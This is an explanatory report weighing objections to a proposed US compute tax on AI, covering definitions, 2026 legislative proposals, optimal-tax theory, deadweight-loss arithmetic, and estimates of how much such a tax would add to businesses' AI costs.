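# Objections to a compute tax: innovation, costs for AI users, and who would pay

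## What a compute tax is and what was said about it in May 2026

A compute tax is a proposed levy on the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In the United States, the idea reached the general press in May 2026, when the Wall Street Journal published an article explaining it. Business Report, a Baton Rouge magazine, briefly summarized that article in *Economists are starting to ask whether AI should be taxed*. According to the summary, supporters hope the tax would offset job losses, slow automation and bring in public money, while critics warn that it might "stifle innovation or simply raise costs for businesses using AI tools".

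The objections about innovation and user costs are separate, because an AI company that absorbs a compute tax has less money to build with, while one that passes it on charges its customers more. The size of each effect would depend on what is taxed, and in May 2026 people were using "compute tax" to mean several different taxes.

MIT's *What Is a ‘Compute Tax’ and Why Is the Idea Gaining Traction?* (2026) gives May 6 as the date of the Journal's article. The university posted this notice because the Journal had quoted the economist Simon Johnson. This report takes the article's contents second-hand, from news digests and from commentators who quoted it.

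### Compute, tokens, training and inference

Compute is processing power. It comes from specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install in large numbers in data centers. Faivre and Cen (2026) explain in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that AI needs these chips for both training and inference. Training builds a model by running it over enormous amounts of data. Inference runs the finished model each time a user submits a query. A company pays for much of its training before it has anything to sell, whereas inference costs rise with use.

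A token is the small unit of text or other data that a model reads or produces, often a word or part of one. According to Faivre and Cen, OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on roughly 240 billion tokens, equivalent to a few million books, and the later Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion. Tokens also measure how much a model is used. Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, says in its commentary *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* that generating text takes relatively few tokens and producing code, images or video takes more. AI companies usually bill by the token, so a tax authority could start from their invoices.

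A token tax would not have a standard unit. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper in favor of studying token taxes, point out that two models can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and that the count also changes with the sentence's language. An alternative is to tax the arithmetic operations the chips perform. Irwin and colleagues object to this with the example of a model that writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, whose developer then finds a way to do the same job with half the operations. A tax on operations would fall by half although the website is worth as much as before, while a fixed charge per token would stay the same. But the tax they propose is a percentage of the billed price, so it would also shrink if the developer cut prices to match its lower costs.

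### What the tax could fall on

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, lists ten taxes on data centers, as well as others such as layoff taxes and wealth taxes. The ones that relate to compute are taxes on equipment, processing time, electricity, tokens and AI revenue.

A tax on equipment would apply to chips and the data centers that house them, either when a company buys them or for each year it owns them. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, an economics newsletter essay opposing the tax, considers this the version people propose most often. The government could instead tax processing time, charging for each hour a chip runs. Albrecht asks how the law would then treat a GPU that is rendering a video game. This is a fair question, because the same chip can be used for AI or for games, and the tax collector would have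 to know which.

Electricity is easier to measure because utilities already meter it. On May 27, three weeks after the Journal's article, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called for an excise tax (a tax on one particular good or service, like those on fuel and tobacco) on the energy that data centers use. She gave no rate in *Warren for TIME* (2026), only the principle that "the bigger the data center, the more they pay". A House bill followed in August. According to Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, proposed one cent per kilowatt-hour for data centers with more than one megawatt of capacity and projected revenue of $1.76 billion a year, which implies about 176 billion taxable kilowatt-hours. Virginia lawmakers have already approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to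 data center electricity. Meters cannot separate the electricity used for AI from that used for email and video storage, so a tax of this kind also falls on a good deal of computing unrelated to AI.

Irwin and colleagues define a token tax as a surcharge on inference at the point of sale. With a 10% tax, a provider that bills a customer $1 for tokens owes the government 10 cents. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested a related tax of 3% on revenue from the use of models. The bill, which Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in August, combines the token tax and the revenue tax. Large AI companies would owe 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more, and both rates would rise if unemployment rose above 5%. The revenue tax would presumably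 be larger on ordinary paid use, so the token tax would matter mainly where a company gives its AI away or uses it internally.

Internal use is a problem for any tax on sales, because a company that runs its own AI service in its own data center doesn't bill itself. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), which Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon released in August, would tax the gross receipts of data center operators at a low single-digit rate. To account for internal use by the largest operators, the government would add up part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, the year's rent, wages and electricity, and a profit margin typical of the technology industry. It would treat the total as the minimum the data center could have earned.

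Economists sort these proposals by whether they tax a stock, which is the equipment that exists, or a flow, which is its use. Suppose a company owns 1,000 chips and half of them sit idle all year. An annual levy on chips costs the company the same as if all 1,000 were running. A charge per chip-hour costs half what it would if they were all running, and a token tax costs nothing until a customer buys something. A tax on the stock therefore discourages building, well before anyone knows how much the equipment will be used.

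Taxes on chips, chip-hours and electricity apply to training, but a token tax charged at the point of sale applies only to inference. A company could therefore spend a year training a model and owe no token tax on it until the model went on sale.

Writers use the term "compute tax" loosely. In *The future of tax policy*, an article for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) reserve it for levies on hardware and computing resources and treat token taxes separately. The press coverage in May used it for both. PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), the fullest summary of the Journal's article, describes one model in which data center operators pay and another in which businesses and consumers pay according to the tokens they use. An objection can be strong against the narrow tax but weak against the broad one, and critics do not always say which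 they mean.

### Who said what

Both supporters and opponents of the compute tax trace it to Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, who proposed a tax on robots in 2017. He reasoned that a robot that takes over a worker's job does not pay the worker's taxes. The lost revenue could be large, since about three quarters of US federal revenue comes from labor, according to Korinek and Lockwood. Osmonbekov reports that Gates recently called for a tax on AI tokens as well as robots.

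The idea of a compute tax reached a wider audience in 2026. Anton Korinek told the Journal that it had come up "only in very select circles" half a year earlier, and that "it really has become much more mainstream in the last three months". Korinek is an economist on leave from the University of Virginia and holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. But Albrecht quotes him from the same article as saying that a compute tax would raise a little money but "would not really make a significant impact".

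Two people supported the tax, Andrew Yang mainly to raise money and Johnson mainly to slow automation. Yang, the former presidential candidate and longtime advocate of a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), said that the biggest AI companies pay too little for the wealth they take in, and wanted the proceeds to go straight to ordinary people. Johnson, a Nobel laureate, called the tax "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation", a line Michel quotes in order to attack it in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*. Gordon and Patel observe in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, a Tax Policy Center post from August, that these goals conflict. If the tax makes companies use much less AI, there is less to tax, and it can raise a great deal of money only if people keep using AI much as before.

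The critic named in the accounts is Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale. He worried that the tax would hit useful applications along with the rest, and that a heavy one could push American AI development overseas. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, accepted that there was a problem but preferred to correct a tax code that already favors machines over workers.

Hardly anyone is named as making the complaint about costs to businesses. Business Report attributes it to "critics". Moneywise's *‘AI is going to gut white-collar employment’*, another digest of the Journal's article, does the same, and says these critics warn of higher costs across the whole economy. Restrepo comes closest, asking the Journal, "Why do you want to increase the cost of all of that?" But "all of that" referred to drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, and Restrepo's point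 was more about losing the benefits of AI than about what anyone pays for software.

On June 8 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, made both objections under its own name. Its *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that the tax would slow productivity growth, send investment abroad and make AI more expensive to adopt, especially for smaller firms. By the end of the month, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, had said of AI that "if you start to tax it, you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere", according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

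Moneywise closes its May case against the tax by quoting Korinek and Lockwood, who wrote that taxing the infrastructure of AI would be "like taxing steel during the industrial revolution". The quote is from their Brookings article of January 8, four months before the Journal's article, and concerns taxes on computing resources and hardware. The same Brookings article supports token taxes on consumers, provided that businesses are exempt. Korinek and Lockwood also oppose the version Moneywise had just described, which charges businesses for tokens, but for a different reason. They object because the cost would cascade from one business to the next.

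Business Report names Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, alongside Yang among those who have "weighed in on versions of the idea". PYMNTS reports that Altman told The Atlantic he no longer favored universal basic income as strongly as before, and Moneywise reports that he has argued for taxing capital more heavily in future. None of the three reports Altman taking a position on a compute tax.

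### The economists' terms

The word "pay" causes much of the confusion in this debate, because the company that sends a tax to the government may recover the money from somebody else. Economists use "tax incidence" to mean who ends up poorer because of a tax, regardless of who sends the money. Wyden's staff write that their data center tax "would primarily be borne by those causing the data center boom", reasoning that the biggest technology companies do most of the investing. That helps identify who would send the money, but showing whether those companies or their customers would end up poorer requires different evidence.

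Pass-through is the share of a tax that buyers pay through higher prices. If a provider owes ten cents on a dollar's worth of tokens and raises its price by ten cents, pass-through is complete. If it raises the price by four cents, pass-through is 40%, and the other six cents come out of its margin or what it pays its suppliers and staff.

How far a provider can raise its price depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price changes by one percent. If a 10% rise in the price of tokens leads customers to use 5% fewer, the elasticity is one half. If they use 20% fewer, it is two, and the provider has less room to raise its price. Supply also has an elasticity, which measures how much the quantity sellers offer changes with the price.

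Some buyers are businesses. Something a business buys to make something else is called an intermediate input, such as a bakery's flour. The same chatbot can be an intermediate input when an accounting firm uses it to prepare tax returns and a consumer product when an accountant uses it at home. A tax on the firm's use adds to the cost of preparing returns, and the firm may charge clients more to cover it.

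Finally, the profit of the companies that build AI has two parts. The normal return is the profit an investor needs to go ahead, and rent is any profit above that. Say investors will finance a data center if they expect to earn 8% a year, and it earns 20%. Eight points are the normal return and twelve are rent. A tax that takes six points leaves investors with 14%, so the data center is still well worth building. If it would earn only 9%, a tax that takes two points would leave 7%, and investors wouldn't finance it. Korinek and Lockwood list unique datasets and monopoly profits among the likely sources of rent in an AI economy, but concede that rent is hard to tell from a normal return in practice.

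## The case that a compute tax would hold back innovation

Governments often tax a product to get people to use less of it. Reason Foundation gives the example of cigarettes, which many states tax at several dollars a pack, and argues that computing is different because so much of what people do with it is useful. Restrepo makes the same point with drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, which run on the same kinds of chips as software that replaces office workers.

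Lawmakers could exempt the uses they like, but Albrecht expects lobbyists to pursue every exemption, and wonders whether medical AI and climate modeling would each get one. Lawmakers could also try to tax only the AI that replaces workers and spare the AI that helps them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (Bloomberg Tax, April 29, 2026, reprinted in full by the Miami Herald) rejects this idea as unworkable because most jobs are bundles of tasks, and automating one task frees the worker for others. If software writes up a nurse's notes, for instance, the nurse has more time for patients, so a tax on that automation would also take away the help.

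### Why many economists would leave inputs alone

Restrepo worries about particular applications. Albrecht extends the objection to all business inputs, using a result he considers the most important in the theory of taxation. In *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971), Diamond and Mirrlees asked how a government should raise money and redistribute income if it cannot tailor taxes to each person. They concluded that it should tax what people consume, not what firms buy from one another. Economists call this the production efficiency result. Production is efficient when firms could not make more of one good without making less of another.

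Suppose a bank can check a batch of payments for fraud with $100 of compute or $105 of staff time, so it uses compute. A 10% compute tax raises the cost of the computer check to $110, and the bank switches to staff. The country now uses $105 of resources on a job it could do for $100, and the government collects nothing. If the government had instead taxed the bank's services to its customers, it would have raised revenue and the bank would have kept the cheaper method.

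Diamond and Mirrlees argue by contradiction. They suppose that the best possible tax system leaves slack in production, so that firms could make more of something without giving up anything else. The government could then lower the price of a good that households buy and never sell, such as electricity, which would make some households better off and none worse off. Households would change their purchases slightly, but the slack would let firms still supply everything people wanted, so the original system could not have been the best possible. A small payment to every household would work in place of cheaper electricity.

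Diamond and Mirrlees also construct a tiny economy in which the argument fails. It has two people and two goods, and each person sells what the other buys, so any price change that helps one hurts the other. The government there does best by leaving some productive capacity unused. They think the example's simplicity makes it misleading, because a real government can always find a payment or a price cut that hurts nobody.

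The best tax system therefore has no taxes on intermediate inputs. Firms that earn no profit have to pass on an input tax in full through the prices of their final goods. If the government taxed those goods directly instead, prices would rise no further than under the input tax, and firms would still choose their inputs by cost. This argument leaves room for a tax on the AI that people use at home, so Korinek and Lockwood can oppose a compute tax and accept a token tax on consumers.

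### Where the production efficiency result can fail

The proof assumes that firms take market prices as given, that the government can tax every consumer good at any rate, and that production affects people only through what they buy and sell. It also assumes either that doubling all of a firm's inputs exactly doubles its output, which leaves no profit under competition, or that the government collects any profit there is. None of these conditions fits the AI industry well.

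Untaxed profit is the most obvious problem for the argument against taxing inputs. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the technical paper behind their Brookings article, expect that market concentration in AI may produce substantial monopoly rents. If existing taxes miss those rents, a tax on an input might capture some that a tax on consumers would not, and Diamond and Mirrlees acknowledge that their conclusion against taxing inputs need not hold when profits go untaxed. Korinek and Lockwood accept that taxing the rents of companies that produce compute would be efficient. But a flat charge per chip also falls on data centers that barely break even. And a seller with market power already charges more than its costs, so buyers use too little compute even without a tax.

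The condition about consumer taxes is especially awkward for American critics. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, a Tax Foundation article that opposes AI excise taxes, notes that the United States is the only developed country without a value-added tax, a consumption tax that credits businesses for the tax they pay on inputs. When economists say that Congress should tax consumption instead of compute, they are comparing the compute tax with a broad federal tax that does not exist. That is a good argument for creating a consumption tax, but a weaker one about what to do until then.

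Income taxes are also a blunt way to compensate workers who lose from a new technology, so a government has some reason to tax the technology itself. Costinot and Werning's *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* estimated how large that tax should be, using evidence on how robots affect the distribution of wages. Their estimate was between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, given current US income taxes, according to MIT Economics' *Should we tax robots?* Werning had thought the figure might be much larger. They also found that the right tax may shrink as automation spreads, even while inequality rises.

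Those numbers are for robots, and compute could differ. But they are some of the best evidence on how much the exception is worth, and they support only a small tax. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the research also supports taxing the use of a technology rather than its developers, because taxing developers would impede innovation. For AI, that would favor a small tax on tokens over a tax on training.

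Jacobs (2015), in *Optimal Inefficient Production*, changes a different assumption. Diamond and Mirrlees treat production techniques as belonging to firms. Jacobs gives individuals their own and finds that the result generally no longer holds. The government should then tax a good more heavily if high-ability people have an advantage in making it. This could extend to AI if it mainly makes high earners more productive, though that is an empirical question whose answer may change from one AI model to the next.

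Side effects on the public are the exception that matters most to people who want to slow AI down. Korinek and Lockwood analyze taxes only as a way to raise revenue and leave social harms and existential risks to other economists. Someone who wants to slow automation, as Johnson does, can accept what Diamond and Mirrlees proved and still favor the tax.

*Optimal Tax with Costly Admin* quotes Diamond and Mirrlees's warning that their theory leaves out practical limits on communication, calculation and administration, which restricts how directly anyone can use it for policy. Some of these limits favor a compute tax and others count against it. A tax collector can find a large data center more easily than millions of chatbot users, but then has to work out which of the center's computing is AI.

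### Data centers as capital

Albrecht also argues that data centers and training clusters are capital, which companies buy now to produce things later. A tax that takes part of the normal return makes the least profitable of them not worth building. He compares this to taxing ladders to protect people who climb coconut trees with their bare hands. He would rather make ladders cheap and tax the coconuts.

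The theory behind this argument dates from the mid-1980s, when Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd separately concluded that a government should not tax capital at all in the long run. A common explanation uses compound interest. If someone invests $100 at 8% a year and the government takes a quarter of the return, the investor earns 6%. After one year the investor has $106 instead of $108, a loss of about 2%. After thirty years the investor has $574 instead of $1,006, a loss of 43%. The tax rate stays the same, but the share lost grows every year, so the tax falls most heavily on long-term investment, the kind that funds data centers.

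Economists no longer agree that the original models support a zero tax. Straub and Werning (2020), in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, reworked them without changing the setup. In Judd's main model, capitalists save and workers spend everything they earn. The best tax on capital depends on how readily capitalists postpone spending when the return on saving rises. If they respond weakly (an elasticity below one), the best tax climbs over time and settles at a high rate. Capitalists who expect heavy taxes later save more now to make up for them, which raises wages and tax revenue for a long while. If capitalists respond strongly, the best tax falls to zero, but this could take centuries. Straub and Werning also reject the compound interest explanation as a sufficient reason never to tax capital.

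Sanchirico (2020), in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, suggests that both answers come from an oddity in how the mathematics treats infinity and have little bearing on actual tax policy. If so, Chamley and Judd's work supports Albrecht's argument less than he claims when he writes that the result holds "even in the short run".

Korinek and Lockwood reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They start with an economy that taxes income from capital, cut that tax to zero and replace the revenue with a consumption tax. They then adjust the tax on wages so that people have as much reason to work as before. People also have more reason to save, and in their model everyone can be better off. They allow that a modest tax on capital may be worth having if a government cannot raise consumption taxes high enough, for example because of evasion, since the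 first few percentage points redistribute a good deal and distort very little.

The arguments above concern taxes on capital in general. The objection to singling out compute is stronger. If Straub and Werning are right, a government might do well to tax capital for a very long time, but their result is no reason to tax a data center more heavily than a warehouse. A tax on one kind of capital pushes investors toward other kinds, which is the same problem as with the bank that switched to a costlier way of checking payments.

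### Benefits that AI companies do not capture

If the arguments so far are right, the tax on a business's compute should be about zero. Albrecht raises the possibility that the government should subsidize compute instead. He starts from the principle, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, that a tax on an activity should equal the harm it does to other people. If the activity benefits other people, the government should subsidize it under the same principle.

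Compute might benefit others in two ways. Chip makers learn by making chips, so production today can lower costs for later buyers who paid nothing toward the learning. Compute may also be a general-purpose technology, a term Albrecht takes from a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Such a technology spreads across many industries, keeps improving and leads people to invent other things that depend on it, as steam and electricity did. Reason Foundation similarly calls AI a foundational technology that inspires "countless follow-on innovations".

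A company might build software for reading medical scans on an AI model made by another company. The model's developer made the software possible but collects only the price of the tokens. The software company's purchases, in turn, give the developer a reason to improve the model, which benefits every other customer. Both companies therefore invest less than would be best for everyone, and a compute tax would lower their investment further. Similarly, Gordon and Patel say a tax on training discourages the work that makes models better.

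Albrecht does not recommend a subsidy. He suspects that most of the learning in chip making stays inside Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, in which case Nvidia already profits from it and there is nothing to correct. He also distrusts arguments from side effects, because anyone can assert that AI has wonderful or terrible ones. He concludes only that side effects do not obviously call for a tax. This seems right, but it also weakens the spillover argument as an objection, since nobody in this debate has measured the benefits or compared them with the harms that worry Johnson.

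### Productivity, steel and tractors

ITIF argues that a tax would hold back economic growth by discouraging companies from adopting AI. The Congressional Budget Office projects that US labor productivity, the amount produced in an hour of work, will grow by 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035. In the 1960s it often grew by over 3%. Over ten years, an hour of work becomes about 15% more productive at 1.4% annual growth and about 34% more productive at 3%. ITIF expects AI to play a central part in any return to the faster rate.

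The gap between those growth rates is large, but ITIF does not estimate how much of it AI would close or how much a given tax would take away. Muresianu, who puts the budget office's baseline slightly higher, at 1.5% to 1.7%, notes that AI might only deliver the growth already in the forecast. He also offers some evidence that slow adoption holds back growth. Federal Reserve research links part of Europe's lag behind the United States since 2000 to lower investment in new technologies, and slow adoption of software is one of many causes of Japan's stagnation. Neither example shows how much a tax of a few percent would slow adoption.

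Critics also compare a compute tax to taxing older technologies. Korinek and Lockwood use the example of steel during the industrial revolution. Steel went into nearly everything that made the country richer, so a tax on it would have slowed the growth that governments relied on for revenue. Daniel Goff, who runs Microsoft's worldwide tax department, told a panel on April 28 that governments had never had "special taxes for efficiency", and gave tractors and bulldozers as examples, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Directors Say Talks to Tax Artificial Intelligence Are Premature* (2026). His argument is about consistency, since these machines also did work that people used to do. But the absence of such taxes in the past doesn't show that a small tax on tractors would have done much harm, and Microsoft, which runs some of the world's largest data centers, has an obvious interest in whether compute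 is taxed.

The Bloomberg editors used electrification as their example. They thought delaying it in the 1880s would have been senseless, and doubted that any official at the time could have designed a tax on it that helped workers, because nobody knew which jobs it would create. Reason Foundation says much the same about AI today and advises keeping the tax code flexible until AI's effects are clearer.

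Some of these comparisons come with evidence. Muresianu writes that tariffs on imported machinery slowed investment and growth in the 1890s. A century later, President George W. Bush put tariffs on imported steel and withdrew them after two years. The economist Lydia Cox, whose work the Tax Foundation describes, found that foreign steelmakers passed almost all of the cost on to American firms. Exports from the industries most exposed to the tariffs fell sharply and stayed low for eight years after the tariffs ended. So a brief tax on an input can do lasting damage to the businesses that use it. But those businesses were competing with foreign firms that did not pay the tariff, and a compute tax would do comparable harm only if foreign rivals could get the same computing untaxed.

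### How the loss grows with the tax rate

Albrecht notes that the economic loss from a tax grows with the square of its rate. The standard approximation is:

lost value = ½ × elasticity × rate² × spending

If buyers spend $100 billion a year on compute and pay the whole of a 3% tax, an elasticity of one means they buy 3% less, giving up $3 billion of compute. That compute was worth at least the old price to them, because they had been buying it, but less than the taxed price, because they stopped. On average it was worth about 1.5% more than it cost, so the loss is $45 million a year. With a 30% tax, buyers give up $30 billion of compute worth an average of 15% more than it cost, and the loss is $4.5 billion a year, which is a hundred times larger for a tax rate ten times higher.

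The calculation leaves out spillovers. To see how much they could matter, suppose every dollar spent on compute brings ten cents of benefit to people who neither buy nor sell it. The ten cents is invented because nobody has a reliable figure.

| Tax rate | Revenue | Lost value to buyers | Lost spillovers at 10 cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $2.9 billion | $45 million | $300 million |
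| 10% | $9 billion | $500 million | $1 billion |
| 30% | $21 billion | $4.5 billion | $3 billion |

Lost spillovers grow in proportion to the tax rate, while the buyers' own loss grows with the square of the rate. At 3%, the lost spillovers are nearly seven times as large as the buyers' loss, but at 30% they are smaller. The case against a low compute tax therefore depends mostly on spillovers. If every dollar of compute did ten cents of harm instead, the 3% tax would prevent $300 million of damage at a cost of $45 million. It would then be worth having as long as the government spent the $2.9 billion of revenue on something worth roughly that much.

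The formula also covers only one year and existing technology. If a tax delays a better model, people lose the use of that model for as long as the delay lasts, along with whatever they would have built on it. The formula ignores the movement of computing abroad and the markups of sellers with market power, which make each lost sale more costly. Its result depends on the elasticity, so the loss to buyers doubles if customers cut back twice as sharply.

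A larger industry would lose more in dollars. Michel cites an optimistic projection of $1.4 trillion in AI spending for 2027. On the same assumptions, a 3% tax on that amount would cost buyers $630 million a year, and a 30% tax would cost them $63 billion. The rates in Casar's bill start at 2% and 3%, toward the bottom of this range. A tax that paid for a universal basic income would need what Albrecht calls "astronomical rates", which would cause buyers severe losses even if compute had no spillovers. ITIF and Reason Foundation object to a compute tax without naming any rate.

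## The case that a compute tax would raise costs for businesses using AI

Most businesses that use AI don't own data centers or train models, so they wouldn't pay a compute tax directly. Critics say they would pay it indirectly, through higher prices. Neither ITIF nor Albrecht gives a figure for the increase, but Albrecht writes that the cost "cascades through every product that uses the model". How much a business would pay depends mainly on how many times the government collects the tax and how much of the business's spending goes to AI.

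### From the data center to the accounting firm

An accounting firm might rent AI software from a small company to read its clients' receipts. The small company buys tokens from a model developer, and the developer rents computing from a cloud company, which bought the chips. The accounting firm deals only with the software company. Conversable Economist's *The AI Market Ecosystem* (2025) points out that public discussion of AI is similarly narrow, concentrating on the newest chatbots and overlooking the suppliers behind them.

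Suppose the government takes 3% of what the cloud company earns from AI, and every seller passes the cost on in full, though in practice some might absorb part of it. The cloud company's charge to the developer rises from $100 to $103. The developer turns that computing into tokens, whose price rises from $200 to $203, or 1.5%. The software company's subscriptions rise from $400 to $403, or 0.75%. If the accounting firm bills its clients $10,000 for the work, the extra $3 adds 0.03%.

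Economists call this an embedded tax because the final buyer pays it as part of the price and doesn't see it on an invoice. The $3 tax can grow as each company passes it on. If the developer and the software company each charge double their costs, it becomes $6 and then $12. The subscriptions then cost $412 instead of $400, which is still a 3% increase. A tax that the government collects once cannot raise later prices by a larger percentage than the tax rate unless sellers increase their percentage markups.

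### Taxes that pile up

A tax on every sale can raise a business's AI costs by more than the tax rate. Suppose the government charges 3% when the cloud company sells to the developer, again when the developer sells to the software company, and again when the software company sells to the accounting firm. If AI is the developer's and the software company's only cost and nobody adds a margin, $100 of computing becomes $103, then $106.09, then $109.27, so the accounting firm pays about 9.3% more. If AI makes up only half of the developer's and the software company's costs, the increase is 5.3%.

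Michel warns that taxes on AI inputs would "pyramid" into a hidden tax that varies with the number of stages in production. This warning fits a tax on every sale, but if only one sale is taxed, the number of stages matters much less than the share of the final price that goes to compute.

Taxes on every sale also favor large companies that do everything themselves. A company with its own data center, model and software makes only one sale, to the accounting firm, so the tax adds 3%, compared with up to 9.3% for the chain of separate companies. The small software company could lose the customer even if its product were better. American businesses already face a milder version of this problem because, as National Review notes, many state sales taxes apply to some of the goods businesses buy from one another.

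The bills in Congress would mostly collect tax at a single stage. Casar's bill would charge large AI companies, so a small software company would owe nothing on its own sales. The taxes would be more likely to cascade if Congress passed several of the bills. Salinas's electricity tax would raise a data center's costs, Wyden's tax would take a percentage of its higher receipts, and Casar's would take a percentage of the model developer's higher prices.

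### The comparison with car parts

Albrecht likens a compute tax to a tariff on imported car parts, saying that a 10% tariff compounds along the supply chain and "becomes a 30% effective tax on the finished car". His essay does not show the calculation, and ordinary arithmetic gives a much lower figure. According to the newsletter Apricitas Economics, none of the most popular cars in the United States is more than 70% American once foreign parts are counted. If foreign parts make up 30% of a car's value, a 10% tariff on them adds 3% to its cost. Even if every part were foreign, the tariff would add no more than 10%.

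Calculations for recent US tariffs show that a tax on inputs becomes a smaller share of costs as it moves along the supply chain. *The Incidence of Tariffs* (Gopinath and Neiman, 2025) found that tariffs on vehicle parts rose by 7 to 19 percentage points in 2025, depending on the type of part. It multiplied the tariff increase on each imported input by that input's share of production costs. The result was equivalent to a new tax on total costs of 2.7% for automakers, 1.06% for manufacturing as a whole and 0.14% for services. These figures are calculated from trade and industry data, and they assume that American importers pay nearly all of the tariff.

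The first of two ways to reach something like 30% is to tax the same part repeatedly. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a car seat capacitor that crossed borders five times during production. If the United States charged 10% of a part's full value on three entries, the part would cost 33% more. The car would cost 33% more only if all its parts made the same trips.

The second is to measure the tax against what the manufacturer has left after paying for parts. Econbrowser's *The Effective Rate of Protection when Inputs are Imported* (2025) uses the example of a $25,000 motorcycle with $15,000 of imported parts. A 10% tariff on the parts costs the manufacturer $1,500. If competition keeps it from raising the price, the $1,500 comes out of the $10,000 left for its workers and owners, who lose 15%. By the same formula, they would lose 30% if parts were three quarters of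 the price. Albrecht's number is therefore possible as a measure of the harm to a manufacturer, but in that case the price of the car has not risen.

Even a small increase in token prices could take a large share of some AI companies' profits. Suppose a software company spends $60 of every $100 in sales on tokens and $35 on everything else, leaving $5 in profit. If its supplier raises token prices by 3% to cover the tax and the company cannot raise its own prices, it pays another $1.80 and loses 36% of its profit. It could probably raise prices if all its competitors paid the same tax. That would be harder if it competed with a model developer that sold similar software and owed less tax.

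Albrecht also suggests that a tax on semiconductors would compound even more, since they are further up the supply chain. But a single tax at a given percentage would add less to the final price if it fell on chips than if it fell on finished computing, because chips make up a smaller part of that price. An earlier essay in his newsletter, Economic Forces' *No. You can't compare tariff rates and income tax rates* (2025), includes this kind of dilution in its model, where tariffs at a given rate do limited harm to households because imports are only about 10% of what Americans consume.

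### What a 3% tax would add to the bill

If AI suppliers passed on a 3% compute tax in full, the effect on a business would depend on how much of its spending goes to AI. An accounting firm with yearly costs of $1 million that spends 2% of that, or $20,000, on AI would pay $600 more, raising its total costs by 0.06%. A software company with the same total costs that spends 40%, or $400,000, on AI would pay $12,000 more, an increase of 1.2%.

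The third is a research company that uses AI as heavily as OpenAI does. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. A 3% tax on that is $72 a day per researcher, or $18,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI does not pay itself list prices, but an outside customer with the same usage would owe that amount. At 10%, the rate DuckDuckGo's Gabriel Weinberg has proposed, the accounting firm's costs would rise by 0.2% and the software company's by 4%, and the research company would pay $240 a day for each researcher.

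Few businesses spend anywhere near as much on AI as the research company. *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, by the corporate spending platform Ramp, uses card and bill payments from more than 70,000 of Ramp's American business customers. The table adds a 3% tax to Ramp's figures and compares them with those for OpenAI's median researcher over a month of 21 working days.

| | AI spending per employee per month | 3% tax |
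|---|---|---|
| Median business | $11.38 | $0.34 |
| Top 10% of businesses | $611 | $18 |
| Top 1% of businesses | $7,449 | $223 |
| OpenAI's median researcher | about $50,000 | about $1,500 |

According to Ramp, even the top 1% spend less than half of an engineer's typical salary on AI per employee, so the tax would come to less than 1.5% of that salary. Ramp's customers spend more on AI than most companies do. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, estimates that the median Fortune 500 company spends well below $100 per employee a year, compared with $136 for the median Ramp customer.

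A survey of executives found higher averages but the same lopsided pattern. In *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) asked in March what companies expected to spend during the year. The average was $2,068 per employee, up from $1,358 in 2025. More than half of companies expected to spend $200 or less per employee, while the top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800. Professional and business services expected to spend $3,470 per employee, and manufacturers nearly $900. A 3% tax on all this spending would cost $6 a year per employee at a company spending $200, and $84 at one spending $2,800.

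Barrero and colleagues estimate total business spending on AI at $280 billion, 3% of which would be $8.4 billion. That overstates what a compute tax would cost, because their question also covered worker training and IT support. Companies planned to raise AI spending by an average of $710 per employee in one year, while 3% of the new total is $62 per employee.

The heaviest users would pay most of the added cost. Fortune (2026) reports that the top 1% of spenders account for about 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from business customers. If the tax raised every customer's bill by the same percentage, that 1% would pay about 80% of the increase. For most businesses the direct increase would be too small to notice, though critics are right that a compute tax could raise costs across the whole economy.

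### When the charge is a fixed amount per token

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that businesses were paying an average of 68 cents per million tokens in September, down 41% from $1.15 in March. Developers had cut prices, and customers were using more of the cheaper models. A 3% tax would have raised the price to 70 cents, still 39% below March. The figures would be very different if the tax were a fixed amount per token instead of a percentage.

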